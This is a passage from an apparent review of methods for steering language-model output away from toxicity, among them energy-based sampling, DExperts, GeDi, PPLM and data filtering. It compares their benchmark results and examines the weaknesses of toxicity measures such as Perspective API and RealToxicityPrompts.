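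On 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity probability was 0.307 for GPT-2 Large, 0.239 for COLD, 0.142 for MuCoLa and 0.111 for BOLT. Human judges found almost no difference between the steering methods, labelling between 15.5% and 16.9% of the texts toxic. MuCoLa also looks worse here than in its own paper, with a perplexity of 35.09 compared with GPT-2's 6.64. Liu, Khalifa and Wang were testing competitors to their own method, BOLT, though Kumar helped them reproduce MuCoLa's results. BOLT did less well when it had to include several keywords, with a perplexity of 34.63 on CommonGen, compared with 25.94 for MuCoLa and 18.55 for COLD.

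### Whether the samples follow the stated distribution

An energy function is appealing because it defines exactly which distribution the texts should follow. In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) argue that COLD and MuCoLa don't sample from that distribution, however long they run.

COLD defines its energy over all soft sequences, almost none of which correspond to actual text. The probability of a region therefore depends largely on the energies of soft sequences that lie between words, and these energies have no meaning for the text distribution.

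MuCoLa returns to real words after every step, but it uses only the gradient at those words, which doesn't determine how their energies compare. For example, a one-word text might have two possible words, with embeddings −1 and +1, and the energy x³ − 3x. The gradient, 3x² − 3, is zero at both words. Their energies are 2 and −2, so the second word should be e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the first. But MuCoLa's update is the same as it would be for a flat energy, so it produces both words equally often.

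Du and colleagues confirmed the problem on a model with a two-word vocabulary, small enough for them to compute the correct distribution. COLD's distribution was far from correct. MuCoLa's was never exact but came fairly close at some step sizes, which may explain why MuCoLa usually performs better than COLD.

MuCoLa's settings add two further distortions. Its noise has a variance of 2ηβ, with β falling to 0.05, whereas an ordinary Langevin sampler has β = 1. Lower noise sharpens the distribution so much that, at β = 0.05, even an ideal sampler would produce a text about a million times as often as one half as probable. The program then returns the most probable draft that met all the limits, not the last one it reached. These distortions make it hard to accept Kumar and colleagues' claim that the results are true samples from the base model, and they may contribute to the repetition in their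 longer texts.

Amini, Du and Cotterell (2023), in *Structured Voronoi Sampling*, had already tried to fix this problem. They divided the embedding space into cells, each containing the points nearest to one word, and gave every point in a cell the energy of that word. They then sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a relative of Langevin dynamics that takes long, smooth paths through the space. Sampling correctly requires the volume of each cell under a bell-shaped distribution, which is infeasible to compute in so many dimensions, so the method assumes that all the volumes are equal. Du and colleagues, who include all three of the method's developers, consider this assumption unrealistic for actual language models.

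Their own repair proposes only real words and applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule to each proposal. The sampler, p-NCG, proposes a new text x′ with probability

q(x′ | x) ∝ exp(−½ ∇E(x)·(x′ − x) − D(x′, x) / 2α)

The first term uses the gradient to estimate the change in energy. The second penalises the distance D between the old and new embeddings, because the estimate is reliable only for small moves. α sets how far proposals can move. In the two-word example, the gradient is still uninformative, but the program always accepts a move to the better word and accepts the reverse only 1.8% of the time, which produces the correct ratio of 55.

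Reducing the step size α isn't a practical substitute for the acceptance rule. It would make p-NCG more accurate for some simple energy functions, but Du and colleagues prove that the time p-NCG needs grows exponentially as α shrinks. They also pair p-NCG with GwL, which changes one word at a time and works better once a sentence is mostly formed.

They tested the samplers on a GPT-2 fine-tuned to write about restaurants, asking for seven types of food.

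| Method | Right type of food | Perplexity | Dist-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, unsteered | 12% | 5.10 | 0.40 |
| FUDGE | 30% | 5.59 | 0.39 |
| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.09 | 0.26 |
| Structured Voronoi Sampling | 92% | 13.90 | 0.22 |
| p-NCG | 96% | 6.82 | 0.23 |
| p-NCG with GwL | 99% | 5.17 | 0.20 |

The corrected samplers followed the request almost every time without raising perplexity much. But the evaluation covered only one narrow task, with 140 20-token sentences per method, and did not include toxicity or sentiment. The samplers also differ in how they propose changes, so the acceptance rule may not explain the whole gain.

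A sampler with the correct long-run distribution can still give poor results in a run of practical length. Mix and Match also applies the acceptance rule, but in COLD's story-rewriting test it stayed close to the original ending and scored lower on automatic measures of coherence. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the method getting stuck near the starting text. A user who needs only one good text may reasonably prefer a biased method that finds it quickly.

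### Discrete methods since 2025

Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, blame the poor balance between fluency and control on the continuous space itself, where small steps often leave every word unchanged. Their method, DAB, combines gradients with ordinary left-to-right writing by keeping two sequences of real words, the response Y and a guide B. The target is

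P(Y, B) ∝ p(Y | B) exp(f(B))

where f scores how well the guide satisfies the constraint. The guide doesn't have to be fluent, because the user never reads it.

In each round, DAB copies the response into the guide and uses the gradient of f to draw a new word for every position at once, favoring words that the gradient predicts will raise the score most. The base model then rewrites the response from left to right, with a penalty on each candidate that grows with its distance in embedding space from the guide's word at that position. If the guide's word is "wonderful", then "great" probably receives a small penalty and "awful" a larger one, and the base model's probabilities determine which nearby word fits the sentence. After several rounds, DAB returns the response that best satisfies the constraint.

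Pynadath and Zhang report that DAB controls sentiment, toxicity and keywords better than earlier energy-based methods, with similar or better fluency and about twice the speed. But DAB doesn't meet Du and colleagues' standard, because it updates the guide in a single step without an acceptance test and always picks the highest-scoring word for the response instead of sampling one.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) keeps the acceptance test and applies it to hard rules, such as the grammar of a programming language. Existing software can enforce a grammar by ruling out every token that would break it, but this distorts the probabilities in the same way as a ban on toxic words. The method uses such software to propose revisions of a complete, valid text, then accepts or rejects them with the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Every draft obeys the grammar, so a user can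 stop early and still have a valid text, but more steps bring the samples closer to the base model's own distribution over valid texts.

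## Detoxification, fluency and speed compared

The DExperts study tested several rival methods on detoxification, using GPT-2 Large as the base model and 10,000 non-toxic prompts. PPLM was so slow that Liu and colleagues ran it on only 1,000 of the prompts. They also included domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), which trains the base model further on non-toxic text and needs no steering afterwards.

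| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, largest pair | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

DExperts reduced toxicity the most, with about the same perplexity as DAPT. If every prompt carried the same risk, the toxicity probability for DExperts would correspond to about one toxic continuation in 180, compared with one in 35 for plain GPT-2. PPLM barely reduced toxicity and made the text less fluent.

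GeDi's perplexity of 60.0 probably overstates how much its steering harms fluency. Liu and colleagues ran it with the repetition penalty that Krause and colleagues used for greedy decoding, but they switched the penalty off for PPLM and list none for DExperts. The penalty rescales the logits so that the highest is 10, then divides the logit of every word already in the text by 1.2. A repeated word with a logit of 10 therefore drops to 8.3 and loses about 80% of its weight in the softmax, even if it is a common word like "the". Liu and colleagues also list GeDi's general settings, not the higher threshold τ that Krause and colleagues chose for detoxification.

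In a separate test, three crowdworkers judged each of 960 pairs of continuations, one from DExperts and one from GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT or GeDi. Against each of the four, they chose DExperts as the less toxic more often than the other model. Its margin over plain GPT-2 was 10 percentage points, and the raters found the two equally fluent. The margin is much smaller than the fall in toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128 because each pair contained only one random continuation from each model, and GPT-2's was seldom toxic. The raters were probably also reacting to differences between texts that Perspective would score below 0.5.

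### Two conflicting results for PPLM

A year earlier, Gehman and colleagues had found PPLM the best of the decoding methods they tried. In their test, it lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.17, whereas Liu and colleagues saw almost no change. Both groups made ten updates per token and used the same fusion and KL settings, and neither group's settings include reranking, but the two tests differed in other ways.

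| | Gehman and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model steered by PPLM | 355 million parameters | 774 million |
| Unsteered model for comparison | 124 million | 774 million |
| Continuations per prompt with PPLM | 10 | 25 |
| Continuations per prompt without steering | 25 | 25 |
| Sampling with PPLM | ten most likely tokens | nucleus, threshold 0.9 |
| Step size | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Toxicity classifier | released with PPLM | retrained for the larger model on the same data |

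The number of continuations matters most for reading the 0.17. Drawing ten continuations instead of 25 lowers toxicity probability without any steering. If every prompt carried the same risk, plain GPT-2's 0.48 would become

1 − (1 − 0.48)^(10/25) = 0.23

Real prompts differ in risk, so the true figure for ten continuations is between 0.23 and 0.48. By the same calculation in reverse, PPLM's result for 25 continuations would be between 0.17 and 0.37. The unequal samples may therefore account for much, but not all, of the reported improvement. The smaller baseline model probably matters less, because Gehman and colleagues found the 124- and 355-million-parameter versions similarly toxic.

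Weak steering probably doesn't explain PPLM's failure in the DExperts study. Liu and colleagues used a step size ten times larger, chosen after trying several values on 20 prompts, and the higher perplexity shows that the updates did change the text. Model size alone doesn't explain the failure either. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) applied PPLM to a 1.4-billion-parameter model, drew 25 continuations per prompt and saw toxicity probability fall from 0.44 to 0.25. The retrained classifier may have given poor gradients, or restricting the sampling to ten tokens may have helped PPLM in the earlier test. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so the rest of the conflict remains unexplained.

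*Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (Kwak, Kim and Hwang, 2022) also lists a toxicity probability of 0.17 for PPLM, but this is probably Gehman and colleagues' measurement rather than a second result in PPLM's favour. The PPLM scores in the two papers match down to the standard deviations, and both sets are based on ten continuations.

### Cleaner training data

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) is the simplest alternative to steering. Gehman and colleagues scored an open copy of GPT-2's training corpus with Perspective, kept the least toxic 2% (about 150,000 documents) and trained the smallest GPT-2 on them for three more epochs. Toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23, while perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 18.0 to 18.6. Training on the most toxic 2% instead raised toxicity probability to 0.77, which confirms that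 the drop came from the choice of documents. They also tried a form of weighted decoding that takes little compute, with a learned bonus or penalty for each word in the vocabulary, but it lowered toxicity probability only to 0.39.

DAPT reduced toxicity less for GPT-2 Large in the DExperts study, where toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.360. Both tests used 25 continuations and a similar kind of corpus. The larger model may need more clean text to change its behavior, though neither study tested this. DAPT also requires a separate training run and model copy for each attribute, and a user can't adjust the strength afterwards.

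Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on C4, a large web corpus, after removing every document that Perspective scored above a set limit for toxicity. Limits of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.44 to 0.28, 0.20 and 0.17. Training each model took about five days on 128 TPU cores.

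The strictest limit made the model considerably worse at predicting text. Its loss on C4 was about the same as that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use distant context to predict a word, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%. Loss rose by 34% on the most toxic documents, where some increase is to be expected, but it also rose by 7% on the cleanest ones, which corresponds to an increase in perplexity of nearly a fifth.

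### Filtering the output

Welbl and colleagues also tried filtering the model's output without changing the model. A BERT classifier trained on people's ratings of online comments scored each continuation for toxicity, and the program accepted the text if the score was below 0.01. Otherwise the model tried again, up to four times, and if no continuation passed, the program returned the one with the lowest score. The table shows toxicity probability for this filter, PPLM, and training on C4 with the 0.05 limit, alone and in combination.

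| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified 1.4-billion-parameter model | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Filtered training data | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| PPLM and filtered training data | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| PPLM and output filter | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Filtered training data and output filter | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The output filter did far better than PPLM, although it amounts to reranking with early stopping. Reranking did little for topic control in the original PPLM study because GPT-2 seldom wrote on the requested topic by chance. Acceptable continuations of non-toxic prompts, by contrast, are common. If every such prompt carried the same risk, about 98% of the unmodified model's continuations would be acceptable, so a second or third draft would nearly always solve the problem. The filter had more trouble with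 toxic prompts, where acceptable drafts are less common.

Combining methods helped when they did different things. Filtering the training data makes a bad draft less likely, and the output filter catches many of the bad drafts that remain. Adding PPLM to these two did not change toxicity probability. When Welbl and colleagues let the models write up to 100 tokens and cut off unfinished sentences, the single methods ranked in nearly the same order on non-toxic prompts. The output filter reached 0.02, filtered training data 0.04 and PPLM 0.22, compared with 0.37 for the unmodified model.

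After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the highest of these automatic scores. They saw little difference in writing quality. The shares of texts they found comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt stayed within 1, 4 and 1 percentage points, respectively, of the unmodified model's. This comparison makes PPLM look better than it is, because Welbl and colleagues first removed its most repetitive samples.

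With the filter, the program generates at most four drafts (in parallel, if desired) and runs a small classifier on each. However, it can't show a reader any text until a draft is complete, which matters more for a long answer than for a 20-token continuation.

### Running time and memory

Liu and colleagues timed the methods on one graphics card. Each parameter total below is the combined size of the models that must be in memory.

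| Method | Parameters in memory (millions) | Seconds per continuation | Time relative to GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, or DAPT | 774 | 0.094 | 1 |
| DExperts, smallest pair | 1,022 | 0.186 | 2.0 |
| DExperts, medium pair | 1,484 | 0.240 | 2.6 |
| GeDi | 1,129 | 0.276 | 2.9 |
| DExperts, largest pair | 2,322 | 0.334 | 3.6 |
| PPLM | 774 | 25.39 | 270 |

With guide models of the same size, GeDi needs less memory than DExperts because it runs one guide twice with different control codes. PPLM adds only a tiny classifier, but it uses more memory than its parameters alone require, because computing a gradient means keeping the intermediate results of each forward pass until the backward pass is finished.

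Krause and colleagues reported a smaller gap between PPLM and ordinary generation. For 256-token texts from GPT-2 XL, they measured 0.060 seconds per token without steering, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. PPLM therefore took 52 times as long as the base model, compared with 270 times in the DExperts study. The PPLM times agree fairly well, since PPLM took about 1.3 seconds per token in the DExperts study on a model half the size of GPT-2 XL. The ratios differ mainly because the unsteered model in that study took less than 0.005 seconds per token. Liu and colleagues probably generated many unsteered continuations at once, which reduces the time for each one. Gehman and colleagues, who used a batch program for GPT-2, reported 0.2 seconds per continuation without steering and 14 with PPLM, a ratio of 70.

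GeDi and DExperts add proportionally less overhead when the base model is larger. Two guides of 774 million parameters triple the memory needed for GPT-2 Large, but would add less than 1% to the 175 billion parameters of the largest GPT-3. PPLM's relative overhead doesn't shrink like this, because its updates run through the base model.

Kwak and colleagues tried to avoid separate guides. Their method, ADLM, keeps GPT-2 fixed and adds one trained transformer block after its last layer. The block takes a label, "toxic" or "non-toxic", and runs once with each, giving every token a toxic logit z⁻ and a non-toxic logit z⁺. If z⁺ is below z⁻, the token's final logit is z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻). Otherwise it is z⁺. As in Schick and colleagues' method, the contrast can only lower a token's logit.

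With the smallest GPT-2, ADLM has 131 million parameters in total, compared with 372 million for DExperts and 709 million for the version of GeDi that Kwak and colleagues tested. Generating 100 texts took 3.56 seconds without steering, 5.45 with ADLM, 10.45 with GeDi, 23.99 with DExperts and 206.6 with PPLM. Liu and colleagues had found DExperts faster than GeDi, but here it was slower despite having about half the parameters, so how a program schedules its models seems to matter as much as their size.

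### Control strength and fluency

As steering gets stronger, each further change to the text removes less toxicity. In the toy vocabulary, raising DExperts' α from 0 to 1 lowers the probability of "stupid" from 0.2 to 0.01. Raising α to 2 can remove at most the remaining 0.01, but it also raises the probability of "lovely" from 0.73 to 0.83 and lowers that of "tall", although neither word is an insult. Liu and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between toxicity and perplexity for α from 1.0 to 2.2.

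In one of their examples, the prompt describes a woman taking pictures with a man in a photo booth and ends with "and watched him". The continuation had him "go about his daily chores like a good girlfriend should" at α = 1 and "play drums on the rooftop patio with his band" at α = 2.

The same strength setting steers harder after some prompts than after others. In Kwak and colleagues' test, GeDi's toxicity probability was 0.23 on non-toxic prompts and 0.17 on toxic ones. DExperts showed the more usual pattern, rising from 0.08 on non-toxic prompts to 0.32 on toxic ones. This fits the two methods' formulas, since only GeDi steers harder when the earlier text looks toxic.

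GeDi's better result on toxic prompts came with a perplexity of 201.1, compared with 95.6 for DExperts and 59.1 for plain GPT-2. ADLM reached the lowest toxicity probability, 0.12, with a perplexity of 159.7. A clean continuation of an abusive prompt is bound to be somewhat surprising, so high perplexity doesn't prove that the writing is bad. In a human evaluation, 45 participants rated ADLM's texts more fluent than those of GeDi or DExperts, but Kwak and colleagues acknowledge that ADLM sometimes produced incoherent text to avoid toxicity.

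### Tests on larger models

An anti-expert has to share the base model's tokenizer, so a new family of models generally needs a new anti-expert. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDETOX*, proposed to do the steering once and reuse the results. They had GPT-2 XL write text while steering it away from a toxic copy of itself, then fine-tuned other models on what it wrote. They scored each text x by

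s(x) = log p(x) − log p⁻(x)

where p comes from GPT-2 XL and p⁻ from the toxic copy. Write τ for the toxic copy's weights minus GPT-2 XL's. If τ is small,

s(x) ≈ −τ · ∇ log p(x)

Training on x moves the weights in the direction of the gradient ∇ log p(x). A high score means that this direction points away from the toxic copy, so training on such a text should make GPT-2 XL less toxic. This argument covers only GPT-2 XL, and experiments would have to test whether the texts also work on other models.

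Lu and colleagues used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of texts with implied hostility towards social groups, and scored the continuations with Detoxify, so their figures aren't comparable with those for RealToxicityPrompts. They also tested the version of DExperts with an anti-expert but no expert, and fine-tuned each model on ordinary GPT-2 XL samples as a control. The table gives toxicity probability on prompts about disability, a subject the toxic model's training text didn't cover.

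| Base model | Unsteered | DExperts, anti-expert only | Trained on ordinary GPT-2 text | Trained on UniDetox text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

Subtracting an anti-expert still reduced toxicity by between a fifth and a half in models with about 7 billion parameters. The control shows that some of UniDetox's effect on OPT and Falcon, but almost none of its effect on Llama 2, comes from training on GPT-2's text, which is apparently blander than what OPT and Falcon write. Lu and colleagues claim the best results for UniDetox on all three larger models, but in their own figures DExperts does slightly better on Falcon, both here and on subjects that the toxic training text did cover (0.30 against UniDetox's 0.33).

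The choice of control strength also affects the comparison. Lu and colleagues tuned DExperts separately for each model and limited its perplexity to 10% above the highest value that UniDetox had produced. On Falcon, one UniDetox setting had a perplexity of 31.6, so DExperts could steer hard, and its perplexity reached 28.7 compared with 10.7 for the unsteered model. On Llama 2 the limit was about 9.9, only slightly above the unsteered model's 8.6. This may be why DExperts halved toxicity probability on Falcon but lowered it by less than a third on Llama 2. (On OPT, the reported perplexity of 28.2 is well above the limit of about 18 that the rule implies.)

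No single strength suited every model. At a strength of 1.8, the anti-expert raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.3 to 69.3, but OPT's only from 17.3 to 25.9. Task arithmetic, which subtracts τ directly from a model's weights, was even less predictable. The same setting gave a perplexity of 25.8 on OPT and 275.5 on Falcon.

UniDetox avoided this tuning but made the text more repetitive. With the learning rate used in the table, Dist-3 fell from 0.45 to 0.27 on Llama 2, although perplexity improved from 8.6 to 7.7. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 41.7% to 36.3% with UniDetox and to 39.7% with DExperts. A lower learning rate preserved most of the diversity but reduced toxicity probability on Llama 2 only from 0.49 to 0.45.

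## How far the toxicity and fluency scores can be trusted

Most of the detoxification results above depend on one set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts, and one classifier, Perspective API. The fluency results depend mainly on perplexity. All three have faults that limit how much we can conclude from a difference in scores between two methods.

### Where the prompts came from

Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts from an open copy of GPT-2's training corpus. They split the corpus into sentences, scored each for toxicity with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the 0-to-1 scale. They cut every sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt, and scored the two halves separately. The prompts average about 12 tokens. Of the roughly 99,000 prompts that remained after filtering, 21,744 scored 0.5 or more and count as toxic.

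Half of the chosen sentences were toxic by Perspective's score, compared with 2.1% of the documents in the corpus. This oversampling was deliberate because toxic text is rare. The toxicity was usually confined to one half of a sentence, so many toxic sentences begin harmlessly. At least 27,000 of the 77,000 non-toxic prompts, or 35%, must be openings of sentences that Perspective scored as toxic. The label "non-toxic" therefore applies only to the prompt, not to its likely continuation. Someone typing ordinary sentences would probably see less toxic text than the benchmark figures suggest.

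Gehman and colleagues also had five models write 10,000 texts each without a prompt. Every model's expected maximum toxicity passed 0.5 within 100 texts, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000. With 25 texts, the smallest GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 without a prompt, 0.51 with non-toxic prompts and 0.75 with toxic ones. GPT-3 is over a thousand times as large but had a similar toxicity probability, at 0.50 on non-toxic prompts and 0.87 on toxic ones, compared with 0.48 and 0.88 for GPT-2. GPT-3's developers had designed its training data to resemble GPT-2's, which may explain the similarity.

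To find out where the toxicity came from, the researchers traced documents in the open copy back to the Reddit communities that had linked to them. At least 2.3 million of these documents also appear in GPT-2's training text. They include at least 40,000 linked from The_Donald, a community Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 from WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned. At least 272,000 came from news sites with low or mixed ratings for factual reliability, and the less reliable sites tended to have a larger share of toxic articles. These counts are lower bounds because much of the corpus has no such records.

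The training corpus affects the toxicity of unprompted text more clearly than that of prompted text. Welbl and colleagues trained their 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, in which only 0.6% of documents are toxic, compared with 4.3% for GPT-2's corpus. Without a prompt, their model's toxicity probability was 0.16, compared with 0.33 for GPT-2. With non-toxic prompts, the probabilities were much closer, at 0.44 and 0.48.

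### The maximum of 25 samples

A simple example shows how quickly both standard measures rise as a program draws more continuations from the same model. Suppose that 90% of a model's continuations score 0.1, another 8% score 0.4, and the remaining 2% score 0.8. The chance that at least one of n continuations is toxic is

1 − 0.98^n

and the expected maximum follows from the same kind of calculation.

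| Continuations per prompt | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

With 25 continuations, this imaginary model looks much like GPT-2. A worst-case measure makes sense for a company that will generate millions of texts, but it is a poor estimate of what one reader will see.

The maximum also distorts comparisons between easy and hard prompts. Steering that halves the toxic share from 2% to 1% lowers toxicity probability from 0.40 to 0.22, but halving the share from 20% to 10% lowers toxicity probability only from 0.996 to 0.93, because 25 attempts will still nearly always include a toxic text. This must partly explain why detoxification methods look weaker on toxic prompts, where unsteered GPT-2 starts at 0.88.

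### Human raters and the highest scores

Gehman and colleagues ran a small check of Perspective's scores against their own judgements. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 human-written documents but on only 80% of 100 GPT-2 texts, and the correlation between their judgements and the scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Jigsaw had trained Perspective on comments posted on Wikipedia and news sites, so machine-written continuations of half-sentences are unlike its training data.

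Welbl and colleagues ran a much larger check, with 300 texts for each version of their model. Very few texts scored high after detoxification, so they oversampled those that Perspective had scored highly and weighted the results to compensate. At least three people, from a pool of 49, read each prompt and continuation and judged whether the continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt, choosing between "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" and "not toxic". The researchers dropped the few "not sure" answers and averaged the rest, counting both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0.

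The methods ranked in almost the same order by average human toxicity rating as by average Perspective score. They had made the text less toxic according to both human raters and Perspective. For the unmodified model, a larger share of raters also called the text toxic when its Perspective score was higher.

The agreement did not hold for the highest scores. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, human toxicity ratings fell as detoxification became stronger. After the strongest treatments, raters disagreed with most of these high scores, many of which were given to harmless texts that mentioned an identity such as "gay". Welbl and colleagues doubt that lowering the scores further would make people judge a strongly detoxified model less toxic. The difference between toxicity probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01 in their comparison of filters may therefore mean little.

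Part of this would happen with any imperfect classifier, because a high score is weaker evidence of toxicity when toxic text is rarer. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a balanced dataset, half toxic and half non-toxic. On such a dataset, a text that scores 0.9 is nine times as likely to be toxic as harmless. If only 10% of a model's texts are toxic, there are nine harmless texts for every toxic one, which cancels the factor of nine, so only half of the texts that score 0.9 are toxic. If steering lowers the toxic share to 1%, that figure drops to about 8%.

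The toxicity score also measures the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how offensive the text is. Welbl and colleagues note that a text scoring 0.7 isn't necessarily more offensive than one scoring 0.5. A mild but unmistakable insult can score higher than a veiled threat, so expected maximum toxicity is easy to misread as a measure of severity.

Human ratings are a noisy standard too. Welbl and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.49 for the unmodified model's texts and 0.48 for all texts together, which they call fair and comparable to earlier studies. Raters chose the "unsure" label only about 1% of the time, so the disagreement seems to reflect different views of what is toxic.

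Some errors come from the 20-token limit that Gehman and colleagues introduced and most later studies kept. Twenty tokens often give too little context to judge a text's meaning. The cut can also split a word and leave a fragment such as "ass", which the classifier flags as toxic. Welbl and colleagues used longer texts in their human study and removed unfinished sentences. Agreement between raters and Perspective tended to improve with length. For much longer texts, however, Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation.

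### When the same classifier steers and judges

A classifier can't detect its own mistakes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are toxic. The classifier catches 90 of these, misses 10, and wrongly flags 45 harmless drafts. Discarding the flagged drafts leaves 865, including the 10 toxic ones it missed. The true toxic share is then 1.2%, but the same classifier would measure it as zero. A second classifier with unrelated weaknesses would find most of the 10, though one trained on comments similar to the first classifier's would probably miss many of them.

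The detoxification studies vary in how independent the evaluation is of the method being tested. The DAPT experiments used Perspective both to select clean training documents and to score the resulting model's output. Welbl and colleagues chose Perspective to filter their training data because it matched the classifier used in the evaluation, but they filtered the output with a BERT classifier trained on comments from the Civil Comments platform. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, used about two million comments from the same platform in a public competition, according to its *Research* page. The toxic and non-toxic models in DExperts were trained on a dataset from one of Jigsaw's competitions.

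Hartmann and colleagues list DExperts among the methods whose training labels came from Perspective, which appears to be a mistake. Liu and colleagues used labels from human annotators for the expert and anti-expert, and used Perspective's labels only for the DAPT baseline. The overlap between DExperts and Perspective is therefore indirect. The DExperts steering models and Perspective were probably trained on similar comments, labeled by annotators with similar instructions, so they may apply similar criteria for toxicity.

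It is hard to say how much this inflates the results. Mix and Match's sentiment accuracy fell by more than 25 points when it was scored by a separate classifier instead of the one that had guided it. Overlapping training data should have a smaller effect than using the same classifier for guiding and scoring. Welbl and colleagues' raters confirmed that the detoxification methods they tested reduced toxicity. The direction of the results is therefore fairly secure, but the ranking of two methods with close scores is not, especially if only one of them learned from the classifier used for scoring.

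Hartmann and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that starts with the training data. Of the 241 papers they reviewed, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. If the classifier wrongly flags some kind of harmless text, filtering removes it. The trained model then seldom writes such text, so it gets a better score from the same classifier. The argument is plausible, but it rests on the review and earlier findings, and the paper doesn't measure the size of the effect.

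### Scores that change

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and users couldn't keep using an older version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group, but warned that scores might change without notice. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effects by rescoring old texts with Perspective.

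Rescoring the 2020 dataset RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 reduced the number of toxic prompts from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper calls this a 49% reduction, but its own figures give 46%.) About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The number of complete sentences scoring 0.75 or more fell from 25,000 to about 5,200.

Many of the largest changes in score were corrections. The toxicity score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores rose sharply for several prompts with swear words inside longer words. The newer version was clearly better on these examples, so the older studies had counted some innocent text as toxic.

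Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the toxicity test in HELM, a public Stanford benchmark that was less than six months old. The test compared 37 models on 1,000 prompts, mainly by toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that are toxic. The new scores changed the toxic fraction of 13 models and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its toxic fraction fell only from 0.107 to 0.090. Many models were so close together that a small change could move one past several others, so the ranking would have been fragile even if the toxicity scorer had not been retrained.

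HELM's figures also can't be compared with those in the detoxification papers. HELM draws five continuations per prompt instead of 25, and under its default settings some models may write the same continuation five times. It counts identical toxic continuations once but still divides by five, so a model that repeated one toxic continuation five times would have a toxic fraction of 0.2.

The most relevant test for steering methods concerns UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022. Its developers scored their own texts but copied the older methods' results from Liu and colleagues, who had done their scoring by early 2021. Within months of UDDIA's publication, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the texts together, and UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236. The older methods' scores also fell, and UDDIA compared less well with them than before. The copied results had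 favored UDDIA because later versions of Perspective scored most texts lower.

Most models in the DExperts study kept nearly the same relative positions after rescoring, though DAPT looked somewhat better. Rankings from a single study, with all texts scored at about the same time, are therefore more trustworthy than rankings assembled from several studies. Drift may also be one reason why unsteered GPT-2 Large scored much lower in Yidou-Weng and colleagues' later study than in the DExperts study.

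Most studies rescore only the continuations and keep the 2020 labels that divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic. Thousands of the prompts labelled toxic are non-toxic by the newer standard, and their continuations lower the average for the toxic group. When Pozzobon and colleagues relabelled the prompts as well, the models' toxicity scores rose again, especially on toxic prompts.

### The end of Perspective and its replacements

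Text can't be rescored with the Perspective API after 31 December 2026, the last day of service according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool, and it attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive preserves old scores for comparison but has none for new texts. To compare a new steering method with DExperts in 2027, researchers will have to score both methods' outputs with another classifier. They can do this for DExperts because Liu and colleagues released its outputs, but not for methods whose developers published only averages.

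Hartmann and colleagues found no replacement that both fixes its version and states clearly what it measures:

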